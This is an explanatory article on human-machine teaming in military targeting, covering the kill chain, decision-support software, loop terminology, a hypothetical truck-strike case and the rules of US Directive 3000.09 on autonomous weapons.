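# Human-machine teaming and meaningful human control over lethal force

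## How a strike decision is made and where machines enter it

Human-machine teaming is the military practice of dividing a task between people and AI-enabled software or robots. Defence planners distinguish two arrangements, as Pentagon officials did in the mid-2010s. In decision-support collaboration, AI analyses data, nominates targets or proposes plans, and people decide and act. In combat teaming, people direct machines that carry out complex physical tasks in battle, such as searching, escorting or attacking. Either arrangement can lead to someone's death, so both face the demand for meaningful human control, which means that people keep enough understanding, time and power over an attack for it to be their decision. Philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about exactly what this requires, but most of the proposed requirements fall under five conditions: the person has information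 about the target, has time to weigh it, and can refuse or stop the attack; the machine behaves predictably; and somebody can be held accountable for the result.

### The kill chain

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. American doctrine has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Two public manuals describe them in detail, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Both have newer editions. The Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions and new civilian-harm requirements in its edition, released on 1 May 2026. Allies work in much the same way. An Italian comment printed in NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) refers to a nearly identical chain, with an extra step, "exploit", after the attack.

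How much time people have to decide depends on when they learn of the target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan, and the planning cycle for American air operations takes 72 hours. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear too late for the plan, and staff may have to complete all six steps in minutes. Planned targets also go through the six steps, but mostly so that staff can confirm decisions they have already made.

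In the find step, which comes before any decision to attack, sensors pick up something that might be a target. The commander has already set priorities and said where to look. Staff decide whether to pass the detection on, keep watching, discard it, or add it to the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack.

In the fix step, staff identify a possible target and locate it. They point more sensors at it, sometimes taking them off other work, and combine the data until they have what doctrine calls positive identification and a location precise enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long the target will stay vulnerable. The U.S. Air Force manual distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, when possible, what it intends to do. The manual also calls the identification decision crucial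 to having a valid target.

Tracking keeps the target in view. The decisions at this step are mostly about which sensor to use and for how long. If the sensors lose the target, staff usually have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

The fourth step, confusingly named "target", includes the decision to attack. Operations staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force) and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians, match weapons to the effect they want, and present options to whoever can approve the strike. This can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. The overall commander of the joint force may delegate approval authority to the air commander, who may delegate it further, to the head of an operations centre or to an aircrew that must satisfy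 criteria before releasing a weapon. Some sensitive targets require approval from someone above the joint force commander.

At the engage step, the order goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it. Identification continues up to and during the attack, in case something on the ground changes. In the last step, assess, analysts look at what the weapon hit, make a first estimate of the damage, and may recommend another strike if it missed.

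Separate offices sometimes handle these steps. But according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps and the assessment by itself, with much less coordination and approval. A single platform could therefore carry out the chain before the current wave of AI, although a crewed aircraft has a person aboard to make the identification.

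### Software that recommends, weapons that select

According to the same manual, the find, fix, track and assess steps mostly require intelligence and surveillance, while target and engage require labour, forces and decisions. Machines that sort data are clearly useful in the first group, and they are now moving into the second.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data on a digital map. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven is a decision-support system, which helps people decide but does not itself release a weapon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of such systems: taking in many kinds of data, generating insights for particular users, letting users build their own displays, automating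 some of the steps that carry out a decision, sharing a common picture, and connecting directly to existing systems. The automated steps can include writing and sending the messages that assign targets to units, so decision support can reach as far as the engage step while a person still fires the weapon.

The gains in speed are large. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 an American army corps used 20 people to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, put Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and 5,000 afterwards, with more than 179 data feeds. These figures measure throughput, not how carefully anyone examined a given target, and Manson worries that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

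Newer tools apply to the target step itself. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, meant to produce options faster. An unnamed official quoted in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* described giving a generative model a list of possible targets and asking it to rank them, taking into account factors such as where aircraft are. People then review the recommendations and take responsibility for acting on them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may well be true, but it leaves open how much of the judgement happens before the final decision.

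Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon system, in US policy, attacks only targets or target groups that a person has selected, though it may still steer itself. For example, terminal guidance software steers a weapon through the last stretch to a target, often after the radio link has been lost. If a person chose that target, the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

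The term "target group" is hard to apply once the group breaks up. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The US definition does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, it becomes hard to say that a person selected what they hit.

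### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe these differences by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", meaning the decision process. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price use the word interchangeably with a process in which an algorithm makes decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A human on the loop can supervise and stop the machine, but it will attack if nobody intervenes. With the human out of the loop, no person has any part in the attack after launch. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, gave Schogol, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, a simple example of what the machine might do by itself: a sensor detects movement, and the weapon fires.

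The loop terms do not correspond exactly to the legal categories. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons, whereas *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, applies "semi-autonomous" to systems with a human on the loop. US policy is consistent with Just Security's usage. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so the ability to override a weapon does not make it semi-autonomous.

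The hardware also does not determine whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can run a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. A change of settings or orders would move them out again. In practice, there can be little difference between being on the loop and out of it. *Warfare* gives the example of the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, where a human may have the means to intervene but cannot monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine.

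Doctrine may be shifting towards human supervision of AI. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026, opening the way to more AI in designating targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the doctrine as covering "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that a human will no longer always pull the trigger. The quoted phrase is weak support for that conclusion, because it does not specify an attack and "actions" could include redirecting a camera.

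### What the person is supposed to check

Three legal duties matter most for whoever approves a strike. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing less harmful means, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

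A person can nominally perform all three and still fail to exercise judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this bias, combined with short decision windows, turns supervision into rubber-stamping. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Fecteau, a US Army officer, more cautiously sees a risk that reviewers will increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it. Both are warnings rather than measurements. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output because it comes from a machine, even when it is right.

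### The truck

An invented case shows how these pieces work together. Rockets have been landing on an army's supply depot, and they seem to come from farmland to the east. A truck is parked under some trees there, carrying a long load covered by a tarpaulin. The load may be a rocket launcher or irrigation pipe.

In version A, the army uses a decision-support system. At the find step, software goes through hours of drone video and flags the truck. The officer in charge has made launchers the top priority but knows nothing yet about this vehicle. At the fix step, the software compares the truck's shape and position with those of past launchers, labels it a probable launcher and ranks it fourth of sixty candidates that morning. An analyst glances at the image and agrees. The later steps all depend on this identification, but the officer has still decided nothing about the truck. While a drone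 tracks the truck, the officer learns only that it has not moved.

At the target step, the officer sees a still image, the ranking, the distance to the nearest farmhouse, an estimate of civilian harm and a suggested weapon. The screen does not show how often the software has mistaken pipe for rockets. The officer can approve, refuse or ask for another look, and in this case approves. At the engage step, a gun crew receives coordinates and an order. They can hold fire if they hear that a school bus has pulled up, but they have not seen the evidence behind the order. Afterwards an analyst, who may not be able to tell what was under the tarpaulin, studies the burning truck and advises on whether to fire again.

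In version B, an officer marks out twelve square kilometres of the same farmland and sends in an armed drone, with instructions to attack any launcher it recognises in the next forty minutes. The officer therefore does most of the work of the target step before there is a target. The officer knows where the rockets seemed to come from, which buildings are on the no-strike list, and that most of the farmers have left. The officer may also know how the drone performed in tests, and whether those tests included farm trucks. The officer uses this information to choose the area, the time limit, the warhead and the kind of object to attack, and has to judge the likely harm to civilians for every place in the area where the drone might strike.

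The drone then carries out the find, fix and track steps. It finds the truck, matches it to its stored pattern of a launcher, and dives. If the video link holds and the drone accepts an abort command, the officer is on the loop, with perhaps a few seconds to notice the pipe. If jamming has cut the link, the officer is out of the loop, doesn't know about the truck, and makes no decision about it at the engage step. Someone has to send another drone to assess the strike.

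Under the US definitions, the weapon in A is not autonomous, because a person picked the truck. The drone in B probably is, because "any launcher in this area" describes a class of object rather than a particular group that someone has selected. The definitions concern who selects the target, but the two officers also differ in what they understood. The officer in A made a decision about this truck, using evidence that software had gathered, labelled and ranked, while fifty-nine other candidates waited. The officer in B never saw the truck, but may have spent an hour studying the ground, the civilians on it and the limits of the machine. It is therefore not clear that the approval in A is a fuller decision than the launch order in B.

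## How defence planners separate collaboration from combat teaming

The terms "collaboration" and "combat teaming" come from the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon plan to stay ahead of Russia and China. The US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced it in 2014, and his deputy, Robert Work, spent the next two years explaining it. Work used "offset" to mean making up for an opponent's numbers without matching them tank for tank. The United States relied on tactical nuclear weapons to do this in the 1950s and turned to precision-guided weapons from 1975. By 2015 Work thought the US lead in guided weapons was eroding, and he wanted AI to provide the next advantage.

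### The Third Offset

In September 2015 Work told a London audience that the strategy would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", Defense News reported. That November Work listed five building blocks, which appear in the official transcript, the US Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*:

- learning machines, which respond to cyberattacks, incoming missiles and other threats that move too fast for people
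- human-machine collaboration, in which machines help people make better decisions faster
- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics and apps for soldiers
- human-machine combat teaming, which uses crewed and uncrewed systems together
- autonomous weapons.

Work hardly discussed combat teaming, remarking "I don't think I have to explain that". The following May, according to DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he defined both ideas in one sentence. Collaboration meant using a computer's "tactical acuity" to help people make better decisions, and combat teaming meant using crewed and uncrewed platforms. Neither definition covers who decides to kill. That question arises mainly under learning machines and autonomous weapons, which are separate items on Work's list.

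The wording of the weapons item also varies. The November transcript has "autonomous weapons", but a month later Nextgov's *Pentagon wants to go all-in on automation* (2015) reported the item as "semi-autonomous weapons". *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016), a Military.com report from that September, has "Networked-enabled autonomous weapons". The month after, Sadler (2016), then a US Navy captain, wrote "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons" in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*. The prefix matters because, under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what a person has selected. The versions alternate, so they don't show the Pentagon moving steadily towards either position. Reporters, or Work himself, may have paraphrased loosely. The lists don't show how much target selection the strategy would have left to machines.

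Sadler reports that the Pentagon's 2017 budget proposal included $18 billion over five years for the Third Offset, $3 billion of it for pairing people with machines. Sadler also expected that learning machines would have to engage targets at increasing speed, "which diminishes direct human control".

### Centaurs

Work's favourite example was chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2005 a tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers to enter, and two amateurs with three ordinary PCs beat grandmasters and supercomputers to win $20,000. Players call such a pairing a "centaur", after the half-human, half-horse creature. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* describes the software as advising and the human as choosing the move. This is purely decision-support collaboration, so it appeals to armed forces that are uneasy about robots killing people.

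Kasparov drew a narrower lesson, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) reprints. The amateurs were good at directing their computers to look deeply into particular positions, and this better process let them beat stronger players who also had computers. For a strike cell, this would mean that changing how officers and software work together may achieve more than buying better software or posting better officers.

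Chess is otherwise a poor guide to targeting. Both players see the whole board, whereas military targets can be hidden. The centaur also had an advantage in 2005 because a good player could still correct a computer's mistakes, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner has little to add. Work defended keeping people in the pair on the grounds that the pair wins. Once the machine can win by itself, the same reasoning favours leaving the person out. Anyone who wants a human to decide on killing therefore needs a reason that does not depend on the human improving the result.

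### The 2024 definitions

The clearest attempt to separate the two terms is a more recent paper, *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024). It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit concerned with competition in AI. It draws on three workshops held simultaneously in London and Washington. The Ministry of Defence and a US Marine Corps laboratory collaborated on the research, but the definitions are the authors' own and have no official force.

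Human-machine collaboration, they write, "focuses on optimising cognitive tasks, particularly decision-making", while human-machine teaming "focuses on more effectively executing a wider range of complex tasks in physical spaces". The two differ in the kind of task, and a machine that works in physical space generally needs a body. They add that the most advanced applications will include elements of both.

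They also distinguish a team from a tool. Teaming is "a complex military process with a feedback loop between the human and the machine", and the loop changes how both behave. If operators send a drone into defended airspace under particular rules of engagement, their instructions limit what it does. The drone then classifies targets without direct help, and its classifications change what the operators decide next, which may change what they tell the drone to do. Artillery has no such loop, because a gun crew can predict roughly what a shell will do and the gun does not produce behaviour or information of its own that the crew must take into account.

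The contrast with artillery is useful because it shows what is new for the person in charge, which is that some of the information they act on now comes from the thing they are directing. But it does not separate combat teaming from decision support. Software that ranks sixty possible rocket launchers changes what an officer looks at, and its next step depends on whether the officer rejects a candidate or requests another image. By this test the officer and the software are a team, even though the software never moves or fires anything.

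Kaushal and colleagues deny that either arrangement amounts to full autonomy, which they take to mean "no human intervention beyond design and initiation". They argue that a team may contain autonomous parts, and that removing one link between a person and a machine only moves the boundary inside the team. In version B of the truck example, the officer and the drone that hunts for launchers plainly form a team while the video link works. If jamming cuts the link, whether the drone becomes fully autonomous depends on what "initiation" includes. If it means only pressing the launch button, then choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target counts as further human intervention, and the drone is still part of a team. If it includes those choices, the jamming has made the drone fully autonomous.

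The authors acknowledge that both arrangements may be "stepping stones" towards greater autonomy, because forces that use them will test the machines, improve the interfaces and learn how to employ autonomous systems. That prediction seems right, and it means that even sincere assurances about today's arrangement are weak evidence of how the next one will work.

### Who gets which job

The UK Ministry of Defence published its note in May 2018 to guide planning up to 2035. The note uses "human-machine teams" to cover both robots and software, but its glossary doesn't define the term. The ministry is more interested in how to divide the work. Machines suit tasks with clear rules and measures of success, such as sorting large quantities of structured data. People are better when the right answer depends on context. For example, a soldier fighting through a town may have to judge whether someone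 holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up.

Kaushal and colleagues agree about these strengths but go further, advising forces to delegate tasks to machines as much as possible and to use people at the limits of what machines can do. The ministry had warned that a similar policy, "automate what you can, leave the humans to fill in the remainder", would produce cheap systems that were less resilient and less effective. The two positions are partly compatible, since Kaushal and colleagues want people to take the tasks they do best, not whatever is left over. Still, a person working at those limits sees only the difficult cases and has not followed the easy ones that led up to them. The ministry noted that people struggle to stay attentive while monitoring, and that somebody who has been disengaged often cannot catch up fast enough in a crisis.

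This becomes harder when one operator handles many systems. In 2016 two British research organisations, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and Qinetiq, found in tests that one operator could handle up to four or five uncrewed systems, provided that none needed concentrated attention. Operators could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, but flying one drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took all their attention, and they ignored the other systems whether or not they meant to. The ministry also cites trials in which operators controlled swarms of 80 or more aircraft that appeared to them as a single entity. This extends their reach, but an operator who sees the swarm as one entity is not examining 80 separate views of the ground.

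The ministry's remedy is to vary the level of automation as circumstances change. An operator would leave low-risk tasks to the machines and take closer control in ambiguous situations, with alerts arriving early enough to be useful. The ministry expected machines to dominate in simple areas that contain only combatants. Because human control would vary with place and time, an operator could go from approving a drone's attacks to only supervising them within the same day.

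The ministry was also concerned that AI used for decision support might filter information until only one rational choice remained, "leading to the illusion of a human made decision". This is an important admission by a defence ministry that an officer can hold full authority over a strike and still contribute almost nothing to it.

The note also made British policy on autonomy less settled, perhaps by accident. Its glossary repeats the official definition of an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard so high that few existing weapons could meet it. But an annex describes autonomy as a matter of degree and notes that in technical discussions even a landmine can sometimes count as autonomous. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, welcomed the new flexibility and attributed it to pressure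 from civil society and Parliament.

Chinese planners divide the work in a similar way. In its national AI plan of July 2017, China's State Council called for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. Chinese military authors use "human-machine coordination" as a general term, and write about coordination between crewed and uncrewed units when they mean something close to combat teaming. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) reports that China also has at least one programme to build "loyal wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that fly with a crewed fighter and take orders from its pilot. The People's Liberation Army does not publish its current doctrine in full, so outsiders can study its terms and equipment more easily than its rules for using them.

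### How the labels drift

In a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Nurkin and Siegel urged the Pentagon to widen its definition of teaming to cover software with no physical form, including decision-support software. They divide teaming into humans, machines, their interactions and the interfaces they use. The machine may be anything from an algorithm to a drone swarm, so long as it has some agency to make determinations. Under this definition, Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis effort, counts as teaming because its software detects and tags objects for human analysts. They point out that most interactions between people and AI involve algorithms with no physical form, and they worry that the Pentagon would overlook these algorithms if it built its definition around robots.

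There is a good case for using the broader term in buying and training, since an analyst needs to know the limits of an algorithm as much as a pilot needs to know those of a drone. The term is less useful for questions about killing, because it doesn't distinguish a machine that writes a list of targets from one that fires a missile.

"Human-machine teaming" was used loosely from the start, before Kaushal and colleagues proposed clearer terms. In November 2015 Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official then at the think tank Work had run, described to Breaking Defense how the department's thinking had changed. Planners had begun with robots working alone and moved on to "manned-unmanned teaming", such as Apache helicopters flying with Gray Eagle drones. Work was widening this to "human-machine teaming", which included computers and people helping each other to think. Scharre called that part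 "cognitive teaming" and said most of Work's remarks were about it.

Their distinction has not taken hold in Britain. The British Army (2022) put "Generating Human-Machine Teams" on the cover of a paper about robotics and autonomous systems. In *Decision-making*, a note for the Ministry of Defence centre that produced the 2018 document, Walker and Smeddle (2024) asked how "human-machine teamed decision-makers" make decisions.

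American usage is no more consistent. In April 2025 the US Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*. According to Aerospace America, the magazine of an American engineering society, the note presents human-machine teaming as the service's way of employing AI in general, to amplify what its personnel can do. The magazine's review of that year puts very different projects under this heading. They include DASH, a series of Air Force experiments with software that advises battle managers, and a test in which fighter pilots managed Valkyrie drones in simulated combat. Another is an Army competition for uncrewed vehicles and sensors that would carry out their missions with "minimal human intervention", which does not fit the idea of teaming as close partnership.

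### Bodies and decisions

Some systems involve both collaboration and combat teaming, even when the terms are used strictly. Work's best example of collaboration was the F-35 fighter, which gathers and analyses sensor data and displays the result in the pilot's helmet. Although the F-35 is a physical machine that carries weapons, Work called it collaboration because its computer helps the pilot make decisions. If the same pilot also flew with a few uncrewed wingmen, that would be combat teaming too. Work also described the American counter-terrorism network of drones, computers, data analysis and special forces as an example of both.

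The table compares five arrangements. Where the sources give no label, it applies the 2024 definitions.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | Who picks the target | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven image analysis | Detects and tags objects | A person | Collaboration; teaming for Nurkin and Siegel |
| F-35 helmet display | Sorts sensor data for the pilot | The pilot | Collaboration |
| Wingman sent to scout | Flies ahead and reports | The pilot | Combat teaming |
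| Wingman told to fire at aircraft that do not identify themselves | Searches and launches | The wingman, under the pilot's rule | Combat teaming |
| Missile defence against a mass attack | Sorts and intercepts missiles | The machine, once people have set it running | Learning machines, on Work's list |

Defence planners choose between "collaboration" and "combat teaming" based on the machine's job and, in most cases, whether it has a physical body. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons instead classifies systems by who makes the lethal decision. Two uncrewed wingmen can therefore share a label even if a person picks the target for one and not for the other. A pilot working with a scouting drone may have more control over an attack than an analyst whose software has already reduced the choices to one.

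The distinction is still worth keeping because control tends to fail in different places. As with the two officers in the truck example, people tend to lose control over what the software leaves out in decision-support collaboration, and over what the machine does after launch in combat teaming. Anyone assessing whether a person is in control should therefore check for the problem that matches the system's role, or for both problems if the system does both.

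In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech in Brussels in April 2016, Work seemed to rule out the difficult cases, promising that humans "will always be the ones who make decisions on lethal force". He then made an exception for large missile attacks. If 60 missiles are incoming, no human can sort them out, so the human makes the decision and the machine does what its programmers told it to do. The human decision here is to start the defence, which is easy to accept when the targets are missiles with nobody aboard. He also firmly rejected a weapon that surveys a group of people and picks one to shoot.

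Work also gave the example of the wingman told to fire, which falls between the examples above. After the November 2015 forum, he told reporters about an idea from Paul Kaminski, a former head of Pentagon acquisition. A fighter pilot might have four uncrewed wingmen and six knobs for assigning their tasks. The pilot could tell a wingman to scan a sector and launch if it received no "friend or foe" signal, the coded reply that friendly aircraft send automatically. An aircraft that sends no reply could well have a crew, and could be a friendly one with a broken transmitter. The pilot has decided on lethal force in the sense that Work allowed for missile defence, by setting a rule for the machine to apply, but has not chosen that aircraft and may not know it is there.

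## What national rules require of each arrangement

Under US policy, a wingman that may fire at any aircraft that does not identify itself is an autonomous weapon system. Senior officials would probably have to approve it before development and again before a unit could use it. If software on the ground instead picked out the same aircraft and recommended an attack, and the pilot agreed and fired, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons would apply to the pilot's missile but not to the software. During 2026, members of Congress tried to narrow this difference, the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the rules, and one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers fought the department over limits in a contract.

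### Directive 3000.09

The US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the original, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the department amended it in 2017. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the version described below, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023.

The 2023 revision was fairly modest. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news item, described the core of the policy as unchanged. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), the revision took account of advances in AI, created a senior oversight group and clarified which office does what. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said one aim was for people inside and outside the department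 to understand the text the same way.

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not the force they apply is lethal. It does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Two other exclusions matter more for teaming. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, such as a scouting drone that finds and follows targets by itself, or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which include most decision-support software.

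### Three categories of weapon

The directive divides weapons into autonomous and semi-autonomous ones, according to whether the machine or a person selects the targets. It also defines operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which are autonomous weapons that let the operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific target group once an operator has selected it. The glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, which excludes a general class of targets or a type such as one model of tank. The drone in version B was sent to attack any launcher it recognised, so it is an autonomous weapon.

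The directive permits a semi-autonomous weapon to perform many functions by itself, including acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, "cuing potential targets to operators", prioritising targets that a person has selected, deciding when to fire, and steering itself on the final approach. The operator must keep control over the decision to select targets for engagement. The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", but in version A the software had already identified the truck as a probable launcher when the officer saw it. The weapon still qualifies as semi-autonomous because the officer confirmed the identification, however little the officer added to it.

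The semi-autonomous category also covers "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch without further guidance from the crew. Their classification depends on the crew's procedures as well as the hardware. The procedures must maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the missile's field of view when its seeker switches on. If another ship has sailed into view by then, the missile may hit it, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

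A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs the approvals required for an autonomous weapon, even if its owners expect to use it mostly in semi-autonomous mode. Commanders need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon or to use it in a way that takes it outside the exemption. Under these rules, if a drone's operator approves each target only because of the drone's settings, the unit using it cannot change those settings on its own authority.

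### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". As Just Security notes, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances in which a weapon operates.

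The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reads it as requiring broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control. A person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The officer in version B, who studied the farmland for an hour and set the boundaries, could satisfy the standard without seeing the truck.

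The standard's flexibility is useful because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot examine each one, and a rule strict enough for an attack on a village would leave the ship undefended. But flexibility also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a weapon fails the standard. Two officials could disagree about whether an hour of planning is enough for a particular drone, and the text would not show which of them was right.

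The more concrete requirements mostly concern whether the machine is predictable. Testers must check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The directive lists jamming, decoys, software errors and human mistakes as possible causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. An acceptable level is higher than the lowest possible risk, which, as the glossary notes, would mean never attacking anything.

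The directive guarantees operators less on the other conditions of control. The interface must give them clear feedback on the system's status, but this may not include information about the target. The directive sets no minimum time for considering an attack. It requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off, but defines only the operator-supervised category by a person's power to end an engagement. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it is hard to see how an operator could do this to a drone that has lost its radio link.

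Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must use appropriate care and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under the ethical principles, personnel remain responsible for the AI they use. These clauses make it harder to blame the machine, but they don't specify how to divide responsibility between the officer who launched a drone and the engineers who trained it.

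### Senior review and its exemptions

The directive's strongest procedural safeguard is senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. These approvals are in addition to the normal process for buying weapons.

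At the development stage, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Test plans must exist, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. At the fielding stage, the developers must have demonstrated that the weapon, its interface and its training allow appropriate judgement, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes that could cause the weapon to fail, whether in the surroundings, the data or the way units use it.

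Approval covers the system that the officials reviewed. The system needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later "substantially differ" from those reviewed. This rule is sensible for a weapon that changes every few years, but it will be harder to apply to a drone whose developers retrain its recognition software every few weeks, since many small changes may add up to a different weapon even if none is substantial on its own.

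Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, so they don't permit a base to install a gun that selects people as targets. They resemble Robert Work's exception for missile defence. But equipment can have people inside it, and a system that no senior official has reviewed under this directive may mistake an aircraft for a missile and kill the crew.

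In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review. The waiver clause does not cover the general duty to design for human judgement, so a waived weapon should still meet that standard, but senior officials will not have checked that it does.

Congress has gradually obtained more information about how the Pentagon uses these powers. Basumallik and colleagues describe requirements in three National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires written notice to the committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of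 the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public record how demanding the review is or whether officials have ever rejected a weapon.

### Software that falls outside

The table applies the 2023 text to several of the cases discussed so far. The judgements about the examples are interpretations, not Pentagon rulings.

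| Case | Does the directive cover it? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate software that ranks possible launchers, as in version A | No, it is not a weapon system | No |
| Unarmed drone that finds and follows targets | No | No |
| Weapon with built-in software that cues targets to its operator | Yes, as semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Yes, as operator-supervised | No |
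| Drone told to attack any launcher in an area, as in version B | Yes, as autonomous | Yes |
| Wingman told to fire at aircraft that do not identify themselves | Yes, as autonomous | Probably, unless it is defending against an attack |

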